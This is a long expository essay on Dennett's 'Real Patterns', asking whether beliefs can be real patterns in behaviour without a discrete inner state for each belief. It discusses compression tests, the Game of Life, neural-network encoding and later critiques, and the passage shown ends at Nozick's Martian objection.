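# Beliefs as Real Patterns: Can a System Believe Something Without a Separate Inner State for Each Belief?

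## The question and the terms it uses

Philosophers call a statement like "Anna believes that there is milk in the fridge" a belief ascription. It helps other people explain why Anna opens the fridge when she is making tea, and predict that she will walk past the shop on her way home. People make such statements all day, and mostly get them right, without knowing anything about brains. Philosophers of mind disagree about what has to be inside Anna for the statement to be true, and in particular about whether her belief about the milk must be an item in her brain separate from her other beliefs.

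In *Real Patterns* (1991), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can believe something without having a separate inner state for each belief. On his view, to say what a person believes is to describe a pattern in what she does and would do. The pattern is real because it lets observers describe and predict her behavior using far less information than a list of her physical details would require. It can exist even if nothing in her head corresponds to her beliefs one by one. Dennett presented this view as quite possibly right, not as proven. His reason was that a parallel view is demonstrably right about simpler things, such as patterns of printed dots.

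Many people are drawn to the opposite view, which Dennett (1981) had already described in *True Believers*. On this view, whether Anna believes there is milk in the fridge is an objective fact about her that must come down to a particular physical state of her brain, so having a belief is like having a virus. On the rival view, having a belief is more like having style or talent, and whether someone has it depends partly on who is asking and why. Dennett took something from each view, arguing that belief is objective but that an observer can discern it only by adopting a certain strategy of prediction.

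### Belief, content and vehicle

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people's behaviour by their beliefs, desires and intentions. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, give a typical example: Sydney walked to the fridge because she wanted a beer and thought there was one in it. People also use folk psychology to sympathise with others and to make sense of their own emotions. Dennett accepts this but focuses on prediction, because he thinks the other uses depend on it.

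Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition, something a that-clause can state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form as a subject, an attitude and a proposition. Anna believes that there is milk in the fridge, and her flatmate may have a different attitude to the same proposition, such as doubt or hope. The proposition is the content of Anna's belief, or what she believes about the world.

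A vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries a content. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" have the same content but different vehicles, because they are different strings of marks. If beliefs have vehicles, they are presumably brain states. A discrete vehicle would be a separable state that carries one belief and can appear, disappear or become active independently.

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an inner representation of it that plays the right role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, then stops thinking about it for several days until a video about molluscs brings it to mind. Kai's belief is a standing belief while it is only stored in memory and an occurrent one when it comes to mind. The best-known version of representationalism is Jerry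 Fodor's language of thought hypothesis, according to which the stored representations are sentence-like inner symbols.

Dispositionalists think that believing something is being disposed to act, think and feel in ways that fit the belief, whatever inner states produce those dispositions. Interpretationists, among whom the entry counts Dennett, think that having a belief is a matter of being well interpreted as having it. Mandelbaum and Ballarini compare such views with the ordinary understanding of personality traits, since people don't suppose that one particular inner state makes someone extraverted.

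Even a representationalist will not want to posit a separate inner state for everything a person believes. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and no brain could store all these beliefs separately. Representationalists usually reply that people store some beliefs explicitly and hold others implicitly, meaning that they could quickly derive them from the stored ones. So the dispute is about the core beliefs, from which the others follow.

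### The physical, design and intentional stances

Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do, which he calls stances. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what the system is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does a simple version of this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. The physical stance works for any system in principle, but it is practical for relatively few.

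To take the design stance, one assumes that a system has a certain design and will behave as designed, and ignores what it is made of. Almost anybody can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at its face, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The prediction fails if the clock is broken or full of liquid helium, and then one has to go back to predicting from physics.

Taking the intentional stance means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. One first works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and finally predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. As a first rule for attributing beliefs, Dennett proposes crediting the system with every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience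 has made available. Attributing a false belief takes a special explanation, which consists mainly of true beliefs. For example, Anna may believe there is milk when there is none, because she believes, truly, that her flatmate told her there was and that he had no reason to lie.

Predicting what people will do from their beliefs and desires can take far less work than predicting it from physics. Anyone can predict that a man will duck when a brick flies at him, but Dennett points out that nobody will ever do so by tracing photons from the brick to the eye and neurotransmitters from the optic nerve to the muscles. Predictions from beliefs and desires are sometimes wrong, though, because people are not perfectly rational.

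Dennett concluded from this that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the full sense. The criterion does not mention inner states. It also looks permissive, because he applies the strategy to clams, thermostats and even lightning. An electrician told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one. The criterion relies heavily on the word "voluminously" to narrow it, since attributing beliefs to a thermostat yields hardly any predictions that we could not already make from its design.

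### Kinematic states and neural networks

*Real Patterns* takes one of its central images from an opponent, Paul Churchland, who thinks there are no beliefs. In a 1981 passage that Dennett quotes, Churchland treats a spoken sentence as a projection, something like a shadow, of an element in the speaker's "true kinematic state". The word "kinematic" comes from mechanics, where kinematics describes the states a system can be in and how it moves among them, while dynamics covers the forces that produce the motion. The state of a swinging pendulum can be fully described by two numbers, the angle and the rate at which the angle is changing. These two numbers can be plotted as a point on a plane, and the point traces a curve as the pendulum swings.

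A theory of thinking needs a kinematics, which is an account of what the states are and what counts as moving from one to another. If Fodor is right, the states are sentences in an inner code, and thinking moves from one sentence to the next, much as a proof does. The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Dealing in Futures*, quotes Churchland's alternative, "a kinematics not of sentences but of high-dimensional activation vectors". An activation vector is a list of numbers that gives the activity of each unit in a neural network.

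A neural network consists of many simple, connected units. Each unit has a numerical activation, and each connection has a positive or negative weight that measures how strongly one unit excites or inhibits another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains that a unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and usually applies a function f to the sum, such as one that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. In symbols, aⱼ = f(Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ). If two units with activations 1 and 0.5 feed a third through weights of 0.6 and −0.4, the sum is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Activations change with every input, while weights change during training. The usual training procedure compares the network's output with the desired one and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer. What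 the network has learned is therefore stored in its weights rather than in symbols, and nothing in the procedure gives each fact its own weight.

At any moment, then, a layer of a thousand units is at one point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and the point moves as the network works. In Churchland's developed view, a brain's kinematic state is its position as it moves through a much larger space of the same kind. He did not yet have this view in full when he coined the phrase. In 1981 he spoke of figures in four or five dimensions, as a guess at what a future neuroscience might describe. He began to engage closely with artificial networks around 1986, according to *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now*, an essay in Philosophy News by one of his former doctoral students.

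Activations at a given moment cannot fully account for belief, though, because Anna still believes that there is milk in the fridge while she is asleep. If her brain works at all like a network, the strengths of its connections presumably sustain that belief, and its activity at any moment draws on only a small part of them.

### Three possibilities

Suppose that neuroscientists examine Anna's brain thoroughly and report that it has no separate state for her belief about the milk. Their report leaves open more than it seems to. There are three possibilities to keep apart:

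(a) Each belief has a discrete vehicle.

(b) Beliefs share a distributed encoding, in which each belief is spread across many elements that also help encode other beliefs, but an observer with the right decoder can still read out each one.

(c) No inner state carries the content, and only dispositions to behave remain.

If (a) is true, a skilled enough surgeon could remove Anna's belief about the milk without changing her other beliefs. Sentences in a language of thought are the standard example of discrete vehicles, but a discrete vehicle need not resemble a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief describes a hypothetical organism that enters one state, alpha, when P is true, and another, beta, when P and Q are both true. Alpha and beta have no parts in common, so they would be discrete without being at all like language.

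A map roughly illustrates (b). Moving a mountain farther north on a map also changes its distance from the coast and the direction a hiker must take from it to the oasis. Anyone can read those facts off the map, although neither has a mark of its own. In a list of sentences, changing "the peak is 15 km north of the river" to "20 km" leaves every other sentence as it was until somebody works out the consequences. Neural networks can go further than maps, since a map still has a separate symbol for the mountain. Clark takes from Churchland the example of a network in which one region of the activation space represents that a mouse is eating sesame seeds. The same units, at other levels of activity, would represent other situations.

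The encyclopedia entry's example for (c) is Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is inside him. The same entry describes a chess program, an example that goes back to Dennett, which almost always ends up trying to get its queen out early. No line of the program contains that instruction, and nobody could quickly derive it from the code. Something inside the machine causes the behaviour, which is compatible with (c), but (c) rules out an inner state with the content "get the queen out early". Clark's view of human belief comes close to this, since he suggests that the only vehicle of such a content may be the whole organism in its surroundings.

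The border between (b) and (c) is not perfectly sharp. Anna's dispositions depend on the state of her brain, so someone with a complete description of it and unlimited computing power could simulate her, watch the simulation walk past the shop, and conclude that she believes there is milk at home. If that counted as reading the belief out of her brain, (c) would be no different from (b). So "reading out" has to mean finding the content in the inner state by a fairly simple operation, without first recreating the behaviour. How simple the operation must be is a matter of degree, and reasonable people will disagree about some cases.

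Still, the distinction matters because a system that "lacks discrete states" could fit either (b) or (c), and an argument may work for one and fail for the other. Evidence that a network stores everything it has learned in shared weights counts against (a) but does not decide between (b) and (c). The objection that a belief must be something inside a person to make her act is a serious problem for (c). It is much less serious for (b), where an inner state can cause the action even if other beliefs share that state.

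Churchland's reasoning shows how easy it is to confuse the two. In a passage that Clark quotes, he assumes that neuroscience will probably find neither sentences in the head nor "anything else that answers to the structure" of individual beliefs and desires, and he infers that folk psychology is false. The absence of sentences rules out only one form of (a). The claim that nothing else answers to that structure is far stronger, because it also excludes (b), and it needs its own evidence. Clark replies that a network with a region for the mouse and its seeds seems to contain something that answers to the belief. He adds that folk psychology could be true even without such a region, because people who ascribe beliefs are commenting on the skills and knowledge of the whole creature.

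### Five positions on the reality of beliefs

Dennett compares five views on whether beliefs are real, including his own. Fodor holds that beliefs are real only if the pattern we find in behaviour using folk psychology is also there in the brain, as formulae in the language of thought. Donald Davidson is a realist who thinks that different but equally good ascriptions of belief to the same person are like Fahrenheit and Celsius readings of one temperature. Dennett defends a "mild realism", on which beliefs are real because ascribing them lets us predict behaviour so well. He thinks two conflicting sets of ascriptions may predict it equally well, with no deeper fact to settle which is right. Richard Rorty, as Dennett reads him, holds that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders. Churchland is an eliminativist, who denies that beliefs exist and expects neuroscientists to find a pattern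 so much better that people will abandon folk psychology for it, except perhaps in daily life.

Of the five, only Fodor needs (a). Dennett and Davidson both like Churchland's idea that belief ascriptions indirectly measure what Dennett calls "a reality diffused in the behavioral dispositions of the brain (and body)". The word "diffused" suggests (b), while "behavioral dispositions" suggests (c), and Dennett does not choose between them.

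## What makes a pattern real

If belief ascriptions describe a pattern in what people do, beliefs are only as real as that pattern. People sometimes see patterns that aren't there, such as faces in clouds, so Dennett needs a test that separates real patterns from imagined ones. He develops this test using examples much simpler than people.

### The compression test

Dennett printed six rectangles of black and white dots, which he calls frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. His program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along every row, which makes five black squares with white gaps between them. He calls this pattern bar code. The program also changed some dots at random, so few in frame D that the squares are almost perfect, and so many in frame F that nobody can see them.

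Suppose someone has to describe a frame to a friend, who will redraw it exactly. She can always send the bit map, which gives the colour of every dot in turn and takes 900 bits, one for each dot. For frame D she can send a much shorter description, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88 ...". By Dennett's test, a pattern exists in some data, and is real, if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who counts a series as random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series itself.

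How many bits the sender saves depends on how many exceptions she has to list. The obvious method is to number the dots from 1 to 900 and send the numbers of the changed ones. Each number takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024 is the first power of two above 900. With 10% of the dots changed, her list of 90 numbers would take 900 bits, as many as the bit map. Yet anyone can still see the squares at that level of noise.

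She can do better by treating the exceptions as a group. If k of n dots have changed, there are C(n, k) possible sets of changed dots, where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k things from n. She and her friend can agree in advance on an order for these sets, and then she only has to send the position of the right one, which takes log₂ C(n, k) bits. For large n this is close to n·H(p), where p is the share of dots changed and

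H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p).

| Share of dots changed | Dots changed | Bits, numbering each dot | Bits, 900·H(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

Describing bar code adds a small fixed number of bits to each figure. At 25% noise the better method saves 170 bits, so the pattern is still there if its description takes fewer than 170 bits. At 50% the method saves nothing, and the pattern is gone. Above 50% fewer bits are needed again, because a frame with 99% of its dots changed is a negative of bar code with nine exceptions.

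The total length of a description is L(M) + L(D|M), where L(M) is the number of bits needed to state a model M and L(D|M) is the number needed to recover the data D from the model. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest*, illustrates this with the string 0110111001101110. Leaving out the instruction to repeat, he counts 2 bits for the model "01 eight times", which gets ten digits wrong. At one bit per error, the total is 12. The model "01101111 twice" takes 8 bits and makes two errors, for a total of 10, while copying out the string takes 16. Gładziejewski stops there and prefers the second model, but the string is exactly "01101110 twice", which takes 8 bits and makes no errors. One bit per error is also too few, because the receiver has to know where the errors are, and naming one of sixteen positions takes 4 bits. The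 second model would therefore need 16 bits in total, the same as copying out the string.

The Kolmogorov complexity of D, written K(D), is the length of its shortest possible description, meaning the shortest computer program that prints D and then stops. If K(D) is clearly less than the length of D, D contains a pattern.

No program can compute K(D) for every D. Suppose one could, and it was a million bits long. Somebody could then write a slightly longer program that went through all possible strings in order, used the first program to compute K for each, and printed the first string with a K above two million. This new program would be little more than a million bits long, but it would print a string that no program under two million bits can print, which is a contradiction. So finding a short description proves that there is a pattern, but failing to find one doesn't prove that there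 is no pattern, because there may be a shorter description that nobody has thought of. Gładziejewski adds that a brain can't compute K either, so he models learning as a search for short total lengths among a limited class of models.

Few frames pass this test. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames but fewer than 2⁸⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 890 bits, so fewer than one frame in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. A frame filled in by tossing coins will almost certainly fail.

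But Dennett made the noise in frame F with a pseudo-random number generator, a short piece of code that always produces the same digits from the same starting point. As he admits in a footnote, anyone who has the code can reproduce the digits. A large enough frame of this kind therefore has a description far shorter than its bit map, so the test, taken literally, counts it as containing a pattern, although that pattern isn't bar code. In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez point out that compressible data contain some pattern, but that compressibility alone does not settle whether a particular candidate is a pattern in the data.

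### What observers contribute

The test does not mention observers, but Dennett also writes that a pattern is by definition something that could be recognised. He reconciles the two by separating whether a pattern exists from how easy it is to see. If somebody split the 900 bits of frame B into groups of four and wrote each group as a single symbol, hardly anyone could tell the result from a random series, although it would contain the same information. Training also affects which patterns people see. Expert chess players can remember a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse when the same pieces are arranged at random. A creature with other senses or interests might easily see patterns that people miss.

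The American philosopher John Haugeland thought that this gave recognition too small a role. In "Pattern and Being", he argued that whether we recognise something correctly depends on the thing itself, but that the standards for correctness come from the higher level. For example, a piece of wood is a rook because of its place in a game with rules, and counting the bits needed to describe the wood would not reveal that. If he is right, compression may show that the data contain order without showing that the order is one of rooks or beliefs.

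Observers also decide how much noise to tolerate. The compression test concerns exact copies, which observers often don't need. For many purposes, the description "bar code with 25% noise" is enough, so frames A and C have the same pattern even though they differ dot by dot. For other purposes, just "bar code" is enough.

Dennett explains the choice between patterns with two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a long series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so his pattern is more complicated, but he is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown claims that his pattern is more real and that Jones's is only an appearance. Jones replies that he is getting rich, which he could not do by betting on an illusion.

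Jones can make more money than Brown despite being wrong more often, because his predictions take much less calculation, so he can place more bets. Suppose that Jones is wrong 25% of the time and Brown 5%, and that each wins or loses a pound on every bet. Jones then makes 50p per bet on average and Brown makes 90p, so Jones will end up richer if he places more than 1.8 bets for each of Brown's.

Measured by description length, Jones's errors over 900 dots take 730 bits to encode and Brown's take 258, so Brown's total is shorter as long as his pattern takes no more than about 470 extra bits to state. Over 9,000 dots that limit rises to about 4,700 bits, because he still has to state his pattern only once. A more detailed pattern is therefore easier to justify when there are more data. But description length does not include the time Brown spends calculating, and Jones defends his pattern entirely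 on the grounds of time.

Dennett thinks that both patterns are real and that there may be no fact about which is right. Evolution has mostly made the choice for us, by building certain compromises between simplicity and accuracy into our senses and our culture. Scientists make similar compromises on purpose, and engineers normally use Newton's mechanics even though they know Einstein's is more accurate. Dennett later has Jones and Brown interpret the same person, and their disagreement in that case is more troubling.

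### The Game of Life

Dots on a page don't do anything, so Dennett moves on to patterns that change over time. The mathematician John Horton Conway devised the Game of Life, which runs by itself on a grid of square cells. Each cell is either on or off and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every tick of the clock, all the cells follow one rule:

- If exactly two of its neighbours are on, a cell stays as it is.
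- If exactly three are on, it will be on at the next tick.
- In every other case it will be off.

Four cells in a square stay on forever. Three in a row turn into three in a column, then back again. The most famous configuration is the glider, a group of five cells that returns to its original shape every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. Other configurations, called eaters, can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair themselves.

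In this world, someone who knows which cells are on and applies the rule will predict everything perfectly. This is the physical stance, and it takes a lot of work. Consider a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells that is empty except for one glider. The bit map takes a million bits. Giving the glider's position, stage and direction takes about 24, which is 20 for the position and 4 for the sixteen forms a glider can have. To find out where the glider will be after 400 ticks, one can apply the rule 400 million times, once for each cell at each tick. As long as nothing gets in the glider's way, one can instead move it 100 cells along its diagonal.

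In the Game of Life, each cell stays where it is and turns on and off, so nothing moves at the level of cells. Dennett asks whether the motion in the game is real or only apparent, and whether gliders are real things or just moving patterns of cell states. Whichever answer people prefer, they can use gliders to predict what will happen, and even as parts to build with.

Mathematicians have proved that gliders, eaters and similar parts could in principle make up a universal Turing machine, a simple kind of computer that can run any program, including one that plays chess against itself. William Poundstone, who wrote a book on the Game of Life, estimated that a self-reproducing version would need about 10¹³ cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and a viewer far enough away to see the whole machine would see something like a hazy galaxy.

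Someone watching this Game of Life chess computer could predict its next move in several ways. She could compute every cell, which Dennett puts at a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand ticks, or about 10¹⁸ applications of the rule. She could instead follow the gliders and eaters, ignoring the empty space and the inner workings of each part. If she realised that the configuration was a Turing machine, she could ignore the gliders too and track only its symbols and internal states. And if she knew that it was playing chess, she could work out White's best move and then which stream of gliders would stand for it. This last method is the intentional stance. She could do most of it in her head, but her prediction would be wrong if the program played badly or if stray debris broke the machine.

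Describing the grid at a higher level mainly saves calculation, not bits. The rule and the starting position already give a compact description of everything that will ever happen on the grid, because the rule generates the rest. Describing the grid in terms of gliders shortens the description of the starting position and removes most of the calculation. Describing it in terms of chess removes nearly all of the calculation, but no one could redraw the cells from a list of chess moves. Dennett defines patterns by the length of exact descriptions, then defends the intentional stance mainly by how much work it saves on inexact predictions. Shorter descriptions and easier predictions usually go together, but they aren't the same thing, and easier predictions matter more for beliefs.

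The philosopher James Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, thinks that the Game of Life can mislead in other ways. It has a lowest level that settles everything above it, and science may never find such a level in nature. Gliders also show up in only one kind of data, whereas scientists normally accept that something exists when several independent kinds of evidence support it, as happened with atoms. And most patterns in science are lossy, meaning that the underlying details can't be recovered exactly from them. The gas laws, for instance, use pressure, volume and temperature to describe some 10²³ particles, and only approximately. Ladyman contrasts this with the exact patterns of the Game of Life, but the contrast holds only for gliders and not for the chess game. On all these points beliefs seem more like temperature than like gliders. For example, what Anna says, what she buys and which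 way she walks home are all evidence of her belief about the milk.

### Does the test let in too much?

The philosopher Tyler Millhouse, with Stephen Petersen and Don Ross, edited a collection of essays on Dennett's paper (MIT Press, 2026). In an interview, the University of Arizona College of Information Science's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), Millhouse says that the collection grew out of a 2022 conference and that Dennett had meant to reply to every chapter but died before he could. The contributors apply Dennett's idea to physics, biology, economics and languages, and they disagree about its scope. Ladyman thinks that to exist is to be a real pattern. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, thinks that the idea explains only part of how physicists' descriptions at different scales fit together, and that mathematical structure has to explain the rest.

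James McAllister's *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026) is the most radical contribution to the debate, arguing that if any pattern is real, then all of them are. McAllister starts from the fact that any data E can be written as E = A + R, where A is any pattern of the same length and R is the difference between the two. The data therefore consist of that pattern plus some noise, whichever pattern one chooses.

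McAllister describes how oceanographers find several patterns in one set of sea-level measurements. The sea bulges at the equator because the Earth rotates. It is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because the Earth's mass is unevenly distributed. At the Panama Canal, the Pacific is about 0.2 metres higher than the Atlantic, for reasons that include tides, winds and salinity. Anyone studying one of these patterns treats the others as noise. McAllister concludes that nothing in the data can separate real patterns from bogus ones, and that every pattern is evidence of something in the world.

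The compression test appears to rule out this conclusion. If someone claims to see fine stripes in frame D, with black and white dots alternating along each row, their description is wrong about half of the dots. Listing the exceptions then takes 900 bits, so mentioning the stripes saves nothing. The bulge at the equator, by contrast, accounts for much of the variation in sea level.

But a message that includes the stripes can still pass Dennett's test. The dots that the stripes get wrong are not randomly placed, so a sender could describe the stripes, add an instruction that cancels them and puts in bar code, and then list the nine exceptions. Her whole message would still be far shorter than the bit map. The test correctly counts this message as describing a real pattern, but it doesn't exclude the stripes from that pattern. It needs a further condition to rule out idle parts like the stripes,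 which the message describes only to cancel.

McAllister expects his opponents to appeal to prediction. A predicate or pattern is projectible if it generalises reliably to new cases. "Bent bar code" is the same as bar code for the first 900 dots and then turns into fine stripes. It fits a 900-dot frame exactly as well as bar code does and takes only a few more bits to state, but it will get half of the next 900 dots wrong if the printer carries on as before. McAllister would reply that bent bar code is still in the new data, only with more noise, and that any limit on the noise is arbitrary.

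This reply is weak because nobody has to choose the upper limit on noise. At 50% noise a pattern saves no bits, just as a gambler who is right half the time wins nothing. McAllister does establish that below this limit there is no further cut-off between real and unreal, so a pattern with 10% noise is no more real than one with 40%. Dennett says much the same about Jones and Brown.

McAllister also argues against compression itself. Suppose a cause leaves a pattern P in an experiment's data, and P gives the shortest description of the data. Then the other causes at work change until P is lost in the noise and a bogus pattern Q gives the shortest description. The original cause is still there, so he infers that compression is a bad guide to what is real.

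This argument has two problems. First, if someone has arranged the other causes so that Q compresses the data, those causes have put Q in the data, so it is no longer bogus. Second, Dennett can accept that P has disappeared from the data while its cause remains, because he says the same about bar code in frame F. McAllister wants to know which patterns are evidence of causes in the world, while the compression test checks whether a pattern is present in certain data. If having a belief requires a particular inner cause, passing the test is not enough to show that someone has the belief.

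Many patterns therefore pass the test, but not all. McAllister mentions astronomers who ignored the traces of atmospheric ozone in their measurements of starlight. Another researcher later used those traces to study how ozone levels had changed over the twentieth century. Both the astronomers and the researcher were dealing with real patterns. Astrology's patterns fail the test because, as Dennett remarks, nobody has got rich by betting on them, though people have by selling them.

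### The choice of language

A more technical worry is that the length of a description depends on the language. A language could use the single letter F to stand for frame F, which would describe the frame in a few bits however random it is. Dennett replies that such names have to belong to a general system. A system that names every possible 900-dot frame needs 2⁹⁰⁰ names, and some of these will take 900 bits. This reply works against a language that treats all frames alike, but not against one that favours frame F. If "0" stands for frame F and "1" means that a bit map follows, frame F takes 1 bit instead of 900, and every other frame takes 901.

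The usual answer is that switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes K(D) by at most the length of a program that translates between them. This length is the same for all data, so it hardly matters when the data set is very large. With 900 dots it can matter a lot, since a translator for the rigged language must contain all of frame F. Suñé and Martínez follow the common practice of using as the standard a machine too small to hide data in.

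What counts as small enough is partly a matter of convention. This shouldn't be much of a problem for Dennett, because a person's behaviour over many years provides far more data than a printed frame, so no ordinary choice of language would decide whether the behaviour contained a pattern. Somebody could still cheat by building the person's biography into the language, but then the language would be as long as the biography.

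### Repairing the test

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), Ladyman and Ross tried to exclude bad patterns with two extra conditions. A real pattern must be projectible, which rules out bent bar code. It must also be non-redundant, meaning that leaving it out loses information about the data. This should rule out patterns with idle parts.

Suñé and Martínez restate the proposal in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. K(D|P) is the length of the shortest program that prints D given P as input. The difference K(D) − K(D|P) is the information that P carries about D. On their simplified version, P is real if it carries some information about D and no simpler pattern is enough to reproduce the whole of D. Fine stripes fail the first condition for frame D, because knowing about them does not help describe it.

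Suñé and Martínez then show that a different kind of bad pattern passes. They imagine three random strings, A₁, A₂ and A₃, of 200 megabytes each. Joined together, these make a 600-megabyte string A, and the data D are A repeated twice. K(D) is therefore about 600 megabytes. A₁ alone is a real pattern in D, since anyone who has it needs only about 400 megabytes more to reproduce D. Now add 200 megabytes of fresh random digits to A₁, and call the result Q. Q carries as much information about D as A₁ does, and no pattern simpler than Q can reproduce D, because that takes 600 megabytes and Q has only 400. So Q counts as real, although half of it has nothing to do with D.

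They fix this by comparing patterns. A pattern Q is dispensable if there is a simpler pattern P such that K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P), meaning that someone who already has P learns nothing more about the data from Q. A pattern is real if it carries information about the data and isn't dispensable. The padded Q no longer counts as real, because A₁ is simpler and just as informative. The longer string A makes A₁ superfluous but isn't simpler, so A₁ still counts as real.

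By the same rule, Jones's and Brown's patterns are both real, as Dennett wanted. Neither makes the other dispensable, because Brown's contains everything in Jones's but is more complicated, and Jones's leaves out what Brown has discovered. The repaired version therefore avoids McAllister's objection that Ladyman and Ross's conditions would leave at most one real pattern in any set of data.

Suñé and Martínez concede that anyone can write down a random string twice and call the result a set of data. By their criterion, the string will then be a real pattern in those data. They reply that the data have to come from actual research, but they leave it to others to say what makes data genuine.

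Millhouse's 2021 paper "Really Real Patterns" addresses a related problem. Before anyone can compress anything, they have to decide which physical states count as which symbols, and with a contrived enough choice they can find almost any pattern almost anywhere. Millhouse therefore asks how long a program would have to be to translate the physical system's states into the pattern. In the Santa Fe Institute's summary of his view, the more complex the interpretation, the less real the pattern is likely to be. The institute's example of a bad pattern comes from neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, after a careless statistical analysis, got what looked like brain activity.

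Suppose someone points to random debris on a Game of Life grid and claims that it is playing a famous game of chess. To support his claim, he draws up a table that pairs the state of the debris at each tick with the next move in the game. With about 35 legal moves to choose from at each turn, a game of 80 moves takes some 400 bits to write down, and his table has to contain all of them. The game therefore comes from the table rather than the debris, and he can't use the table to predict any move after its last entry. With Dennett's chess-playing machine, by contrast, the same key translates gliders into moves in every game, so its length stays fixed however many moves it is used to predict.

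Millhouse's criterion also measures how simply a belief can be read out of a brain. If a short program can find Anna's belief about the milk in the state of her brain, that supports a distributed encoding. A program so long that it effectively contains the belief already provides no such support. The criterion makes the reality of patterns a matter of degree, and it leaves open which physical states to start from.

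For beliefs, the choice of starting point matters a great deal, and Dennett starts from behaviour rather than brains. He doesn't count the bits that folk psychology saves, and it is hard to see how anyone could, so he argues instead that the alternatives are obviously impractical. The compression test also doesn't require a pattern to have a tidy source. Dennett printed a second set of frames in which something like bar code emerges from a process with no sharp edges.

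## How beliefs could be real patterns without matching inner states

Dennett does not number the steps of his argument in *Real Patterns*, but it comes to this:

1. Folk psychology predicts what people do far better than chance, and at very little cost.
2. Predictions can only succeed like this if there is a pattern in what people do.
3. Whether a pattern is real does not depend on the kind of process that produced it.
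4. To have beliefs is to behave in the pattern that belief ascriptions describe.

So people can really have beliefs, even if no discrete vehicle in their heads corresponds to each one.

Without premise 4, the argument would show only that human behaviour contains a real pattern. An eliminativist could agree with that and still deny that beliefs exist.

### How well folk psychology predicts

In an example from Dennett's *True Believers*, Mrs Gardner's husband phones to say he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The prediction takes a few seconds and will probably come true whatever the traffic is like.

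Such predictions are usually rough. People can often tell that a trader will avoid certain shares today, or that a politician will side with the unions against his party, but nobody can say exactly which shares the trader will buy or which words the politician will use. Chess is one of the few cases where we can measure how much such predictions help. Dennett estimates that in a typical position perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves are worth considering. If there are 35 legal moves and a player always chooses one of the best six, knowing that she wants to win saves log₂(35/6), or about 2.5 bits per move. Over forty moves, that saves about 100 bits, or somewhat less if she sometimes blunders.

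Like his opponents, Dennett takes the success of everyday predictions for granted, and he never measures how often they come true. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, grants that ordinary people explain and even predict each other's behaviour with "a facility and success that is remarkable", but thinks folk psychology gets too much credit for this. He argues that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, or how anyone manages to hit a moving car with a snowball, and that it has hardly improved since Sophocles. People have also abandoned most of its former uses, such as explaining the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury. He suspects that much of its apparent success comes from people applying it selectively and forcing interpretations to fit.

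Most of this does not count against premise 1. Folk psychology may be good at predicting who will come to dinner even if it can't explain sleep. The suspicion about selective use is more serious, because people rarely keep count of their failed predictions, and many of their successful ones don't depend on beliefs. Anna walks past the shop without stopping most evenings, so someone who knew only her habits would usually be right about tonight. A fair test would compare folk psychology with predictions from habit rather than with chance, and folk psychology should do best when something breaks the habit. If Anna's flatmate texts her that he has finished the milk, anyone who reads the message will expect her to stop at the shop, while someone who knows only her past evenings will expect her to walk past. Mrs Gardner's phone call is a similar case.

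### What the Martians miss

Premise 2 is almost true by definition, because nobody can keep beating chance at predicting a random series. Dennett considers the reply, on Rorty's behalf, that this success might be an illusion if people who interpret each other in the same way merely assure each other that it works. He responds by comparing folk psychology to a nautical chart. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart shows where the hazards are. Similarly, a prediction that a car will arrive with a bottle of wine in it doesn't come true just because the neighbours agree on it.

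It is harder to say whether the pattern exists for everyone or only for observers with limited minds. Dennett credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with raising this doubt. Nozick imagined Martians with a perfect command of physics who could track particles and predict, days in advance, what the ticker tape would print as the closing value of the Dow Jones index. They would have no more need to ascribe beliefs to people than a clever engineer has to ascribe them to a thermostat. If people count as believers only for observers without that command of physics, it is hardly an objective fact that people have beliefs.

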